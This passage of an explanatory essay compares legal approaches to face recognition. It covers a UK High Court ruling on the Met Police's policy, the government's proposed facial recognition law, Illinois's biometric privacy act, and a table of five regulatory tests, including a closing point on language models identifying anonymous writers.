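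Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police can interfere with privacy only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges found that the Met's rules met this standard. Its policy allows cameras in crime hotspots, at protected sites and major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior approval and an assessment of how each deployment affects people's rights.

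The judges looked at how the Met chooses whose faces go in the gallery and where to use the cameras, not at how many faces the software compares. Rules on those choices can stop an officer from adding a personal enemy to the gallery, but they can't prevent false matches, such as mistaking a man for his brother. The court reviewed only the policy of September 2024, which the Met adopted after officers had stopped Thompson.

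The judges said they weren't assessing whether the technology was good policing. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Thompson is black, for example, but he and Carlo brought no separate claim under equality law. Starkey (2026) says in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the decision was "set to be appealed".

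The government plans new rules in a Police Reform Bill. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, promised a law under which police would use face recognition only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". If officers needed solid grounds for that belief, the rule would raise the base rate of wanted people among those scanned, and so the precision of alerts. Without that requirement, it would rule out very little, because wanted people could be present in almost any busy street.

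The government also promised independent testing for bias, a separate code for businesses, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The watchdog could matter more than the wording about wanted people, because it could compare forces' results and object to deployments that rarely find anyone.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it didn't explain how to measure necessity and proportionality, or who would decide whether a particular use works. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to present the bill to Parliament. In *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King's Speech* (2026), Big Brother Watch calls for a stricter law that would limit police use of facial recognition to the most serious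 cases.

### One rule for both uses in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 does not distinguish between verification and search. Before a private company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must explain the purpose in writing and get written consent. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional.

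People have used the law against both checks and searches. The amusement park company Six Flags scanned a 14-year-old's thumb for his season pass, and in 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that his mother could sue without proving further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for faces in users' photos. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States.

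A company can't escape such a law by describing its search as verification. The law also applies as soon as the data is collected, so it covers a gallery of faces before anyone thinks of a new use for the images. However, it treats a time clock that checks a worker's finger much like a search engine that identifies strangers. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that claims over its employees' finger scans could cost more than $17 billion, although the scans had mostly let staff see their pay and use computers. In 2024 the state limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company.

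The law exempts government agencies, so it wouldn't have prevented any of the wrongful arrests by police. Whether it applies also depends on who holds the data. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Apple's Face ID because the face templates stay on users' own devices.

### Five tests compared

These laws and rulings suggest five facts that a rule could treat as decisive. The table applies each one to harms from face recognition, police searches, language models and identity checks.

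| Decisive fact | Example | Harms it would catch | Harms it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | EU definition of verification | Wrongful arrests after face searches; false alerts at stadium gates | Ration refusals; single lookups repeated until they amount to a search |
| Consent | Illinois | Strangers using face search engines; galleries that companies reuse for a new purpose | Ration refusals, if hungry people agree to the check; ICE's face searches, because the law exempts government |
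| Distance and active involvement | EU "remote" category | False alerts from street cameras; mistaken searches of security footage | False alerts at stadium gates; ration refusals; writers named from their posts |
| Who holds the data | Illinois's Face ID ruling | Leaks and new uses of central databases | Arrests based on mugshots police already hold; names in a model's memory |
| What happens after a hit | Kentucky's ruling on arrests based only on a match | Wrongful arrests; ration refusals, if the law requires a fallback | Stalking; accurate lists of protesters |

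The number of comparisons is the easiest of these to determine, because an engineer can read it from the system's design. It is also the easiest to evade, since a rule applied to each WhatsApp lookup separately would have classified billions of them as checks.

Consent works best when people can refuse without losing much. A phone owner who dislikes face recognition can type a passcode instead, but a household that needs its ration will agree to almost any check. Consent also can't govern a search for a fugitive, who would never give it, so even a strict law needs a separate rule for police.

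Rules about what happens after a hit address wrongful arrests most directly. A rule requiring police to find evidence that didn't depend on the suspect's face would have helped Dillon and Angela Lipps. Such rules still let an accurate search help an investigation. The same approach could protect people when a check fails, for example by requiring a ration shop to accept another document instead of refusing them food.

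But a stalker won't apply for a warrant, and a government that wants a list of protesters may be satisfied with an unverified one. To stop them, a rule has to prevent the search or keep the database from existing. The EU's scraping ban and Google's decision to leave location history on phones both do this, but they also prevent some searches that would have solved crimes. The European Parliament's position on message scanning is a compromise that would require a judge's approval.

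Biometric laws of any design also leave a gap for language models. The AI Act bans companies from scraping billions of faces to build a recognition database, but it doesn't ban them from collecting the public posts that language models can use to identify anonymous writers. General data protection law may restrict a company that collects these posts in Europe, but it is much harder to enforce against one person running a downloaded model at home.
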